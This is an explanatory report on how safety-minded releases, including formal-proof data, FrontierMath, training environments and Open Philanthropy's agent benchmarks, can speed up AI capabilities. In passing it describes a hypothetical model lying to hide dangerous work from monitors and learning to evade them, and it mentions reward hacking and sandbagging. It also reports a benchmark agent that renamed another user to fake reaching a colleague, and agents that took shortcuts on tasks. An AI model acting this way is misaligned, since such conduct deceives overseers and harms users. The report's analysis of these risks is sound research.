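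Four months later, Anthropic shared new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the newer US cryptography standards. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, found that the results help both attackers and defenders. One result lowers long-term confidence in the kind of lattice those standards use. It is not a practical threat at present because it requires a large quantum computer and far more computation than earlier attacks. Other results strengthen the case for cryptography based on a different kind of lattice.

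On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

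These findings all show how much mathematical skill can now help attackers, but none shows an effect of training on formal proof. Anthropic links the HAWK result to the general ability that has let models solve research problems in mathematics. It names Python and the mathematics program Sage among the tools the model used, but no proof assistant. Published experiments have mostly found that training on formal proof brings small gains elsewhere, so a public set of Lean exercises probably contributed little to these discoveries. But if a developer found a way to make a model much better at mathematics in general by training it in Lean, the model would probably get better at breaking ciphers too.

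Verifying software doesn't protect against this kind of discovery. A verified library implements a cipher exactly as its designers specified, so if the cipher's mathematics is weak, the library is too. The verification of Signal doesn't prove that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, because nobody knows how to prove that.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is plainly right for HAWK, because the weakness was found before anyone relied on the scheme. It is less certain for cryptography already in use, because defenders have to replace it everywhere, while an attacker needs only one forgotten system. If a weakness affects encryption, replacing the cipher also won't protect messages an attacker has already recorded. Defenders benefit from knowing about weaknesses first only until an attacker finds them too, and the companies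 themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

### Whether developers need outside help

Dalrymple and colleagues give an economic reason to expect too little investment in verification. The first good specifications and proof methods are expensive, but they make verifying later systems much cheaper, so each company has some reason to wait for others to pay first. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted researchers to build a large database of correct programs, with specifications and proofs, like the existing databases for mathematics. Such a database would also be excellent material for training AI.

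ARIA's experience suggests that the proving itself no longer needs this help. The programme had set aside £18 million to adapt AI models to its methods. In 2025 it cancelled that part just before applications closed, and later moved the money into tools. Dalrymple explained that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive "soon by default", because leading models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant.

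Events have supported that forecast. Within a year, Anthropic and Google had both verified widely used software with general models. Start-ups have announced verification projects too. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes Harmonic's use of its AI agent to verify software and hardware, and a newer company's plans to prove AI-generated software correct.

In the same interview, Dalrymple said ARIA would release its toolkit as open source so that leading AI companies could use it to improve their models' formal reasoning. He thought tasks such as verifying a firewall could be "invaluable" training material for them. He called this a win-win, because better models would make the tools more useful. ARIA intends this release to help AI developers, whereas most of the releases discussed so far helped them as a side effect.

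Dalrymple's claim that companies will acquire the skill anyway is in tension with the claim that ARIA's tasks are invaluable. The first implies that the tasks add little to the skill, while the second implies that they may speed up the development of models that can do much else. Both claims could be partly true if the toolkit mainly changes which proofs companies train their models on. A model trained on proofs about firewalls may be more useful to a water company than one trained on olympiad problems, even if the two are equally good at proof in general. No published experiment has tested this.

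The case for outside money is stronger where the customers are scattered or poor. Dalrymple's favourite first project was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. Somebody also has to write specifications that the public would accept, and persuade regulators that a proof describes the actual system. Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance after the programme ends in 2027 as an open question, and an AI company has little reason to take that on.

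### Which of the claims hold

The claim that checking takes little effort holds for the proof, but not for the specification, which people still have to read and understand. The claim about verified software is the best supported of the four if it is limited to software flaws. It fails for most of the physical and biological dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to cover.

The claim that proof skill adds little danger is plausible for training that improves only formal proof, but false for mathematical ability in general. Nobody has shown where the boundary between the two lies in the most capable models. The claim about underinvestment was reasonable in 2023, but it now applies mainly to specifications, auditing tools and the protection of neglected infrastructure. The case for calling a release protective is much stronger if it supplies those than if it only makes models better at proving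 theorems.

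## Selling tests and training environments to AI developers

AI companies buy many kinds of tasks from outside suppliers, including formal proofs. Some sellers come from organisations that study AI's risks, and a few say their products will make models safer. In 2024 OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and got access to most of the answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about this arrangement.

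### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI created FrontierMath to help researchers and the public measure how good the leading models are at mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

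Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed its partnership with OpenAI around that time but did not explain the terms until January 2025, after contributors and other researchers complained.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

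Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, yet Epoch acknowledged that many of them did not know. Those who did not know had no chance to refuse to work for OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted it should have pushed harder for openness from the start.

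Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. An OpenAI employee went further, saying the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. One forum commenter found this believable because Epoch had only begun writing the problems around September, which left little time to use them before December. The held-out set was still unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. The project's lead believed the score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until testing the model on that set.

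### What the access was worth

FrontierMath would be easy to turn into a training environment. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short function that returns the answer. A program then scores the answer 1 or 0, and that score is already a verifiable reward.

But 300 problems make a small training set compared with the roughly 15,000 maths problems the Tülu 3 team used. OpenAI could have gained more by using FrontierMath to choose between training methods or model versions, since very hard problems with reliable answers are useful for that. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training, not this use. The OpenAI employee's statement does rule it out, but only for o1 and o3, and outsiders can't check the statement.

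The held-out set is a partial check. A model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have. Suppose an honest model has a 25% chance of solving each problem, and Epoch compares its score on those 50 with its score on 250 others. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{0.25\times0.75\times\left(\tfrac{1}{250}+\tfrac{1}{50}\right)}\approx 0.067$$

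So even for a model with no unfair advantage, luck could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. The held-out set could reveal wholesale memorisation but probably not a small advantage.

OpenAI could also easily have hired mathematicians to write similar problems. Epoch reportedly paid around $300 to $1,000 per problem, or about $90,000 to $300,000 for 300. It would have been harder for OpenAI to produce a test that outsiders regarded as independent, and the jump from 2% to 25% was a highlight of the o3 launch. The deal therefore probably did more to draw attention to o3 than to improve its mathematics.

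Epoch later tested OpenAI's models itself and got different scores from OpenAI's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better agent program, more computing power or a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

Epoch AI has since changed its disclosure rules more than its terms of access. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI's *Funders* adds a public commitment to disclose such agreements, and lists two more OpenAI commissions in 2026, including an audit of FrontierMath's data. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the benchmark. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them.

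Epoch AI describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that some of its projects advance AI and others slow it down. It chooses projects for what they add to public understanding. It also tries to charge companies at least as much as a consultant would, so that its donors don't subsidise those companies. This pricing doesn't prevent staff from taking the expertise they acquire at Epoch with them when they leave.

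### From Epoch to Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, left to start Mechanize. They announced that the company would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". According to The Decoder, Mechanize simulates offices with email, Slack, code editors and web browsers. An AI agent working there gains reward for completing a task and loses reward for failing. Besiroglu compared building these environments to "creating a very boring video game". The company began with software development.

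Mechanize's founders have never presented it as a safety project. People on AI safety forums objected because the founders had come from Epoch. Epoch's biggest donor, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funds a great deal of AI safety work and had given Epoch over $13 million between 2022 and 2024. One forum post compared Mechanize to Anthropic, as another company started by people with ties to effective altruism that could end up accelerating AI. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. There was also an outcry beyond the forums, which *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) connected to the founders' aim of replacing all human workers.

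One critic accused Mechanize's founders of "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". When another commenter asked for a source, the critic conceded that it was too strong to say they had definitely built the company while working at Epoch. A third commenter, who had discussed the matter privately with others, thought the founders had taken nothing improper from Epoch's funders. They had gained skills and a reputation at Epoch, as employees usually do, and the commenter did not consider that a betrayal.

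The founders' main defence is that automation would be enormously valuable. In their announcement, they said most of that value was out of reach because of shortcomings in current models, such as unreliability and trouble carrying out long plans. One of them objected to the tone of the criticism after a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI company. A critic accused the founders of claiming that everything is already determined, so that they need not feel responsible for it. If they do believe this, it is a weak defence, because building a technology sooner has consequences even if somebody else would have built it later. Christiano accepted this point when people criticised his work on RLHF.

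Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI is probably small, though. Synaptic, which sells data on start-ups, lists a $9.1 million funding round for Mechanize in April 2026. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. Dataconomy reports that Mechanize works with Anthropic and has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. The round would cover about 18 salaries of that size for a year.

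### An argument about selling good behaviour

Other sellers want developers to train on their environments to make models safer. An environment might penalise a model for lying about whether it finished a task, or for taking drastic action that nobody requested. In late 2025, commenters argued about such products under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a LessWrong forum post by Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Kidd thought the field gave researchers too much status and founders too little.

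The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, disagreed. Posting as habryka, he warned that encouraging young people to start AI safety organisations would by default produce "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments that get sold to big labs". He guessed that such environments largely make things worse, and was fairly confident that they don't make things much better. Kidd answered that he knew of only two training-data start-ups that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

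Another commenter argued that building the environments was good overall, although people with a deep understanding of AI risk could usually do something better with their time. One reason was that misbehaviour in today's models is so common that it could hide something worse. A model secretly working against its developers might write insecure code on purpose, but models already write insecure code all the time for innocent reasons, so a developer who caught it would not learn that it was deliberate.

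The same applies to monitors, which are programs that watch a model's work and flag anything suspicious. Suppose a model carries out 100,000 tasks, wrongly reports success on 2,000 of them through carelessness, and lies about two more to conceal something dangerous. If a monitor catches every false report, its reviewers have to read about 1,000 cases for each dangerous lie. If training reduces the careless reports to 200, they have to read only about 100 for each lie. The training helps only if it does not also teach the model to hide its dangerous lies from the monitor.

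The commenter was less sure of two other benefits. Some of these environments might reduce real misalignment as well as its symptoms, at least until models become vastly more capable than people. A model that flatters researchers less might also be especially useful for alignment research, where it is often hard to tell whether an answer is right. Flattery does less damage in capability research, because researchers soon discover the model's mistakes when experiments fail.

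The commenter thought the main downside was that AI companies would look more competent and less reckless than they are. Better-behaved models would cause fewer of the minor disasters that might alarm the public before a major one. But the commenter thought it more likely than not that fairly ordinary safety methods, applied well, would be enough to align AI systems that could take over the research. On that view, it would be strange to withhold an easy improvement just to make companies look bad.

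The commenter added that a company could explain away a disaster by promising to use more safety environments next time and citing research showing that they would have prevented it. If the company had already used them, it would lose that excuse. Warnings would then be rarer but more informative. Researchers could also preserve some of the warning by training a model without the environments and publishing any alarming behaviour that resulted, though a laboratory result would probably frighten the public less than a real accident.

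### The Wikipedia example

Habryka was interested in safety environments that train models to monitor other models, but he expected most safety environments to serve as generic training data for making models "more helpful". For example, he imagined someone selling an environment in which a model learns to navigate Wikipedia, on the grounds that it would reduce hallucination (models making things up). He called this "a straightforward capabilities push".

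*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) introduces a similar task, in which a model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another by following links within a limited number of steps. The paper presents it as a test of planning, reasoning and knowledge of the world, not as a cure for hallucination. A developer who rewarded models only for reaching the target page would mostly be training those skills, because a model that admitted it was lost would get no more reward than one that falsely claimed to have reached the target.

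The scoring rule makes the difference. Suppose an environment gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers ($c=0$), the model should always guess. With $c=1$ it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with $c=3$ only when it is more than 75% sure.

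Even a rule like this rewards capability. If $c=1$, a model that answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, scores 20 points. It would score 60 if it learned to admit ignorance on the other 40, and 100 if it learned the right answers to them. The developer therefore can't tell from a rising score whether the model has become more honest or more knowledgeable. That would require measuring safety and general capability separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

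Claims about hallucination are also hard to compare. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing tests define hallucination differently, so a remedy that works in one setting may not work in others. Its benchmark checks models against reference worlds. A customer buying an environment to reduce hallucination would need evidence that it works on several kinds of task.

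Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported a result that counts against the strongest version of habryka's argument. It used probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to detect likely hallucinations and provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small Google model, fell by 58% when the probes were also running while the trained model answered questions. The model's scores on standard benchmarks did not drop. Goodfire also found that the probe still worked as a monitor after training, so the model had not simply learned to evade it.

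This is good evidence that training can reduce hallucination without depending on a general gain in ability. It is weaker evidence about the products habryka had in mind, because Goodfire tested a training method, not an environment for sale. The result is also about mistakes, and a model that lied deliberately might be better at avoiding a probe. A model that makes fewer things up is also worth more to customers even if its benchmark scores stay the same, as happened with InstructGPT.

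### Giving developers better targets

Some safety advocates want to use developers' habit of chasing benchmark scores. *Race to the Top*, a forum post, argued that safety benchmarks would make progress easier to track, give researchers a professional reason to work on safety and help regulators audit AI systems. It predicted that too few good benchmarks would appear without deliberate effort, and recommended that researchers clarify traits such as honesty and power-seeking before anyone tried to measure them.

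BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, observes that when companies release a model, about half of the tests they report measure general ability and the other half measure danger. Hardly any measure whether a model can help with safety research, defend a computer network, speed up vaccine development or check facts. BlueDot wants people to build tests of these skills and sell them to AI companies as training environments, with each test's scoring guide used as the reward.

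To find suitable tasks, BlueDot suggests asking a model to repeat a finished safety project and noting where it gets stuck, or asking safety researchers to spend a couple of weeks logging every time an AI tool falls short. One of BlueDot's sample tasks gives a model the genome of a new pathogen and asks for the ten earlier papers most relevant to developing a vaccine. BlueDot thinks two people could build a first batch of about 100 problems in a month. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, a batch that size would sell for between $20,000 and $200,000.

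BlueDot warns against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language". It counts better Python programming as a general capability, but better use of TransformerLens, a toolkit for studying the inside of language models, as a contribution to safety. That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. BlueDot imagines a researcher keeping a log of frustrations, including invented citations and a model that takes ten exchanges to understand a codebase. Any company would want to fix both, and the fixes would help capability researchers as much as safety researchers. The vaccine task has a different problem, which is that someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous might want some of the same papers.

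A task is more likely to help safety more than capabilities if it teaches a skill that few people outside AI safety need, such as using TransformerLens. Training on such a task could still improve a model's general programming ability. BlueDot reports no training experiment that measures this effect.

### What safety-minded firms sell

Several companies now sell, or hope to sell, such products. Sandbox AI offers automatically generated environments designed to provoke deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The company says on its website that it is still raising money to deliver the first set, so there are no results yet. A developer could use such environments to test a model for these behaviours or to train the model not to show them. If it used the same environments for both, it would no longer have an independent test.

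Ocarina Labs cites BlueDot's post as its playbook and is developing a tool, Quaver, that builds a complete test world from a written description. Another firm, Andon Labs, specialises in testing whether agents stay safe and coherent over long tasks. Ocarina says Andon makes about four benchmarks a year by hand for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If Quaver works, it could make safety tests much cheaper, but customers could just as easily use it to build a test world for an ordinary office job.

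None of these firms has published a measurement of how its environments change both a model's behaviour and its general ability. Companies that sell ordinary training environments make bolder claims. Deeptune, which has built hundreds of environments for leading AI labs, says they have already contributed to recent advances in how well agents use computers (Fortune, 2026). This is the company's account of its own product, but better computer use is what its customers have been paying for.

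A firm with a safety mission may also struggle to learn what effect its product had. Barber and Denain found that sellers often can't see how customers use their environments. One founder thought it would be hard to learn even whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to collect good examples for a model to imitate. Before the sale, a seller could train an open model in its environment and measure the model's honesty and general ability before and after training. That would show what the environment can do, though a customer could still change the scoring rule.

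## Open Philanthropy's agent benchmark programme

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, which was Epoch AI's biggest donor, offered to pay for benchmarks of how well AI agents do difficult real-world work. Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were worth it. She had first sought the opinions of 47 people who worked on AI risk, and most of those who replied agreed. The foundation later awarded $25 million. Some of the money supported tests that governments have run on new models, and some went to researchers who also build training environments.

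### A disagreement that old benchmarks could not settle

When Open Philanthropy announced the programme, experts disagreed about agents built from language models. Some expected these agents to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others expected them to change a few industries and then stall. Existing benchmarks did little to settle the disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who were worried about the danger from AI and experts who were sceptical of it made the same predictions about MATH and MMLU scores, so the scores could not show which group was right.

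Most tests of agents used games or small errands, such as finding the café nearest to a library. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that would give warning before agents could replace workers in large professions, cause destruction on a large scale, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. A high score had to mean that an agent could do the real job. The hardest tasks had to be important and take a human expert at least a few hours. One example was making a million dollars, a test proposed for AI systems by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. Scores also had to rise gradually as models improved, for instance through partial credit, so that a dangerous ability would not appear without warning.

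Applicants could sacrifice other qualities to get these. A benchmark could be slow and expensive to run, need human graders, give different results on different runs, and contain only ten or twenty tasks. Such a benchmark would be nearly useless for reinforcement learning, which needs many tasks and thousands of cheap grades. Partial credit makes a benchmark more useful for training, because a model can learn from earning a few points on a hard task. Open Philanthropy made these choices to get realistic tasks, so any protection against training was a side effect.

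Open Philanthropy refused to fund projects whose main aim was to design better agents, but accepted that applicants might improve an agent somewhat while finding out what it could do. It also acknowledged a real risk that the benchmarks themselves would speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a set of slides for a webinar that month, has a page on "capabilities externalities". The presenter suggested keeping some benchmarks private, but thought that for most, the benefits of better governance and wider agreement about AI's abilities outweighed the acceleration.

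### The unilateralist's curse

Cotra consulted other people to avoid the unilateralist's curse. This is the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead when many people could each start it alone, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Suppose $n$ funders could each pay for a project that would do harm, and each has a probability $p$ of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is

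$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of error, the chance that at least one funds a project by mistake is about 89%. If six of the ten had to agree first, it would be under 1%. A funder who is keener on a project than the others therefore has good reason to ask what they think. This applies strongly to a public benchmark, because one funder can pay for it alone and nobody can take the tasks back once others have downloaded them.

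### What the 30 respondents thought

Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years, and tried to include academics, company staff and policy specialists and to cover different schools of thought. Cotra sent them a one-page summary of the risks and benefits and a four-page description of the projects she hoped to fund. Her covering email argued that the work would convince people that superhuman AI was near, if it was, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to what models could do. Christiano had made a similar case for sharing information about what models could do two months earlier.

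Thirty people replied. The main question was whether the programme would do more good than harm, leaving aside whether Cotra could do something better with the time. Cotra published these answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Ajeya, 2023), where an RFP is a request for proposals:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
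| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

People were less comfortable with the idea on first instinct. Sixteen liked it, 11 were torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong feeling.

The low response rate can't explain the result. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But "positive" meant only that respondents were as confident as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy, which for some people may be little more than 50% confidence.

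Eight people let Cotra publish their individual answers, and four of them gave reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered "positive" but thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to do. Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, was also positive. He was even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which he thought were more focused on safety and less likely to advance AI in general.

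Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, had no idea whether the programme would do more good than harm. Soares thought the tests had a good chance of giving false reassurance or failing to measure the real problems. Even a good test would help only if people had a workable plan for responding to signs of danger, and Soares saw none. Soares thought developers would either carry on regardless or realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down. Soares would have preferred people to start work immediately on hard limits to what AI systems can do. This is a more serious challenge to the programme than the worry about acceleration alone, because if nobody would act on a warning, the tests would not justify even a small acceleration.

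Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, was torn but leaned positive. His view depended a lot on how far the programme would fund or encourage research into making the best models more capable agents. Spending $5 million to train a leading model on many game environments seemed bad to him, but training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. His warning about safety start-ups two years later also concerned training environments.

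### How much the survey could show

A commenter on the survey argued that an independent party should have designed and run it. Cotra had much influence over the field's funding, chose the 47 people, and began the email by announcing a wish to launch the programme. The survey was also not anonymous, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason not to annoy the funder. The commenter took no position on the programme itself.

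These criticisms are fair, and all of them suggest that the survey overstated support, though nobody can tell by how much. Soares and Habryka expressed doubts under their own names, so at least some respondents did not feel obliged to agree. Another respondent, Christiano, is married to Cotra. She disclosed the marriage and made his organisation's testing group, ARC Evals, ineligible for the money.

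A vote also corrects only for mistakes that people make independently. Everyone in the survey had read the same summary by Cotra and worked in the same small field. Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5, but it is hard to judge one's own independence. Habryka chose 5 but acknowledged learning a lot about the subject from other people in the field. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not unusually optimistic among specialists in AI risk, but much weaker evidence that those specialists were right.

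### The complaint about two grants

By July 2024 Open Philanthropy had awarded $25 million through the programme and closed it to new applicants. Its companion call for broader research, *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, had closed that May after awarding $2 million.

Several of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants were for tests of dangerous abilities. It gave $2.9 million to a Stanford University team led by Percy Liang for a benchmark of hacking skill, $2.1 million to a New York University team for a similar purpose, and $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University for a benchmark of AI research ability.

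Other grants funded tests of ordinary professional skills. Open Philanthropy gave $1,045,620 to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who helped make SWE-bench. Koushik Sen's team at the University of California, Berkeley, received $739,866 for another software engineering benchmark. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a benchmark of the online work of software engineers, managers and accountants. A further $517,693 went to a data science benchmark. The seven grants described here add up to $8.7 million, about a third of the programme's total. More than half of that $8.7 million went to hacking tests, and a third went to tests of ordinary professional skills.

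Open Philanthropy had ruled out paying for better agents, but *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, July 2024) objected to its grants to Narasimhan and Neubig because both also build agents. Narasimhan had said his goal was to build intelligent agents that learn from experience. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an open-source agent, then called OpenDevin, that writes software without human help.

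The foundation had anticipated part of this complaint. In the webinar, Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme, said that a team often has to build a good agent to show accurately what existing models can do. Nadeau still expected most of the effort to go into measurement. Another commenter suspected that the Carnegie Mellon grant was paying directly for OpenDevin and wanted more transparency. The grant's stated purpose was a benchmark, though that does not rule out some work on OpenDevin.

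Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies large-scale risks, replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the good part of someone's work even if another part is harmful. The money could end up subsidising the harmful part, but he thought it unusually easy to tell whether someone had made a good benchmark. He also considered "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, because it covers some of the best and some of the worst things people could do.

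He agreed that a benchmark can speed up research by giving people something to aim at, and thought this would matter more as AI came closer to having major effects. But he expected that without these grants, developers would have aimed at other benchmarks that were about as good, while the public would have had less information. Even so, he was mildly sceptical of the grants, because he suspected that most projects like these are underwhelming.

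The two halves of this argument about substitutes are hard to fully believe together. If developers could easily have found an equally good benchmark, the public could have read its results instead. The argument is strongest for tests that developers had little reason to create, such as a test of how much harm an agent could do. It is weaker for software engineering, where SWE-bench was already informing the public and guiding developers before Narasimhan received the grant.

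### A simulated company

In December 2024, Neubig's group released *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that probably came from the Carnegie Mellon grant. It covers the kinds of work the grant described, and its subtitle repeats the programme's phrase "consequential real world tasks". The benchmark simulates a software firm with its own websites for code, documents, project management and chat, and language models play the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks range from setting up a database to filling in a tax form, and took 20 people about 3,000 hours to make.

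Each task has several checkpoints worth points. The score for a task is

$$0.5\times\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent completes the whole task and 0 otherwise. In one task, an agent has to plan the next stage of a software project. It moved the unfinished work to the new schedule and notified the people responsible, which earned all three points for those steps. It then copied the project's code but failed to run a script on it, which earned one point out of two. It did not write the report or respond to a manager's feedback, which were worth three more. It therefore earned four points out of eight and scored 0.25.

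This is the gradual scale that Open Philanthropy had wanted. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Most models did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, though many people would find the office work easier. One agent could not find the person it needed to ask on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

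These results probably could not settle the argument between sceptics and those who expected rapid automation, because both sides could cite the agents' 30% completion rate. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their tasks were fairly straightforward, and warned against concluding that any particular job was at risk.

The team suggested that agents were better at coding partly because high-profile benchmarks such as SWE-bench had led developers to focus on coding, and partly because far more training data for it was public. If the first explanation is right, a popular benchmark of office work could lead developers to focus on office work instead. The team released the whole environment, including the programs that grade the tasks, so developers could also train on it. But 175 tasks make a small training set, and each run of a task with the best model cost about $4.

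### Grantees who also built training environments

Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley grant for a benchmark built with Repository2Environment (R2E), the team's system for turning public code into tasks with automatic tests. *GSO* (2025) credits "the R2E OpenPhilanthropy grant" and presents a benchmark of about 100 tasks in which agents try to make real software run faster, which is close to what Open Philanthropy had asked for. Two strong models of the time succeeded on fewer than 20% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each, and often tried easy shortcuts. The team hoped the benchmark would help in "building more capable SWE-Agents" (software engineering agents), so a grantee could follow the rules exactly and still hope to advance the ability it was measuring.

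Jain, Sen and colleagues had also made the training environment R2E-Gym. The model they trained with it solved 51% of SWE-bench Verified when it made 26 attempts at each problem and other programs helped choose the best. It was the first open model to compete with commercial systems such as OpenAI's o1 on that test. The programme's rules would have excluded a project to train better agents and test them on SWE-bench, and the stated purpose of the Berkeley grant was a benchmark. But a team that can automatically turn code into graded tasks can produce a training set as well as a test with little extra work.

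Yang and colleagues thanked Open Philanthropy for funding SWE-smith but did not specify a grant. Their paper introduced both training tasks and a new benchmark in nine programming languages, so the money may have been meant for the benchmark. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also helped pay for the work.

Without Open Philanthropy's money, developers of open models would probably still have had similar training material soon. SWE-Gym came out before SWE-smith, whose makers also had public grants. But these releases, which the leading companies could also use, helped developers of open models catch up. A funder worried about who controls dangerous AI might count that as a separate harm.

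The clearest benefits came from tests of dangerous abilities. By 2025 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used two of the programme's benchmarks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The two were Cybench, which tests hacking, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. The tests informed the officials Open Philanthropy had wanted to reach, though it is not clear that the results changed any decision.

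### The 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited a new round of proposals. Sixteen AI companies had by then promised to take precautions if their models reached certain levels of ability, and the foundation worried that existing tests were not good enough to support those promises. It offered to fund benchmarks, research on how to interpret test results, and research on how outsiders could test models without creating security risks.

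The rules for benchmarks were narrower than in 2023. Applicants had to explain how the ability they measured could contribute to a global catastrophe. The foundation was most interested in tests of AI systems' ability to do AI research, hack, undermine human oversight, and master unfamiliar competitive situations. It preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general ones, so it favoured a hacking test over a coding test, and a test of the hardest steps in an attack over both. Uesato had expressed a similar preference in the survey. A benchmark of ordinary office work would have had difficulty getting a grant under these rules.

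The tasks also had to be harder. In 2023, tasks that took an expert a few hours had been enough, but the foundation now expected to need tasks that would challenge the world's best experts for days. One reason was that models were already nearing the top scores on some existing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Another was that Cybench measured only an early stage of the most dangerous hacking skills. The foundation wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

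It also asked applicants to keep a representative part of each test private and to compare models' scores on the public and private parts. This mainly guards against contamination and does much less to prevent acceleration. The foundation addressed acceleration more directly by inviting proposals for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous abilities into "optimization targets".

Open Philanthropy also favoured finely graded scores, tasks that give an agent feedback as it works, and compatibility with Inspect, a free testing tool from the British government's AI safety institute. These features help testers, but they would also help a developer who wanted to train a model on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

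A benchmark for a specific danger can still measure an ability that companies want to improve. The foundation put AI research first on its list, and noted that developers have strong economic incentives to make their models better at it. A test of whether a model can automate AI research is directly relevant to catastrophic risk, but it is also one of the most attractive targets a safety funder could give a developer.

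The foundation continued to support work under the 2023 call after closing it to new applicants. In April 2025 it recommended $265,000 over two years for Daniel Kang, a professor it had supported before, to build more tests of hacking, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. These tests fit the foundation's newer preference for testing specific dangers.

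## How labs, evaluators and funders decide what to release

The leading AI companies have detailed safety policies, but the rules that trigger a safety review apply to models. Makers of benchmarks, datasets and training environments mostly decide for themselves how much to publish. Withholding a set of tasks can keep developers from training on it, but they may still compete to raise their scores on it.

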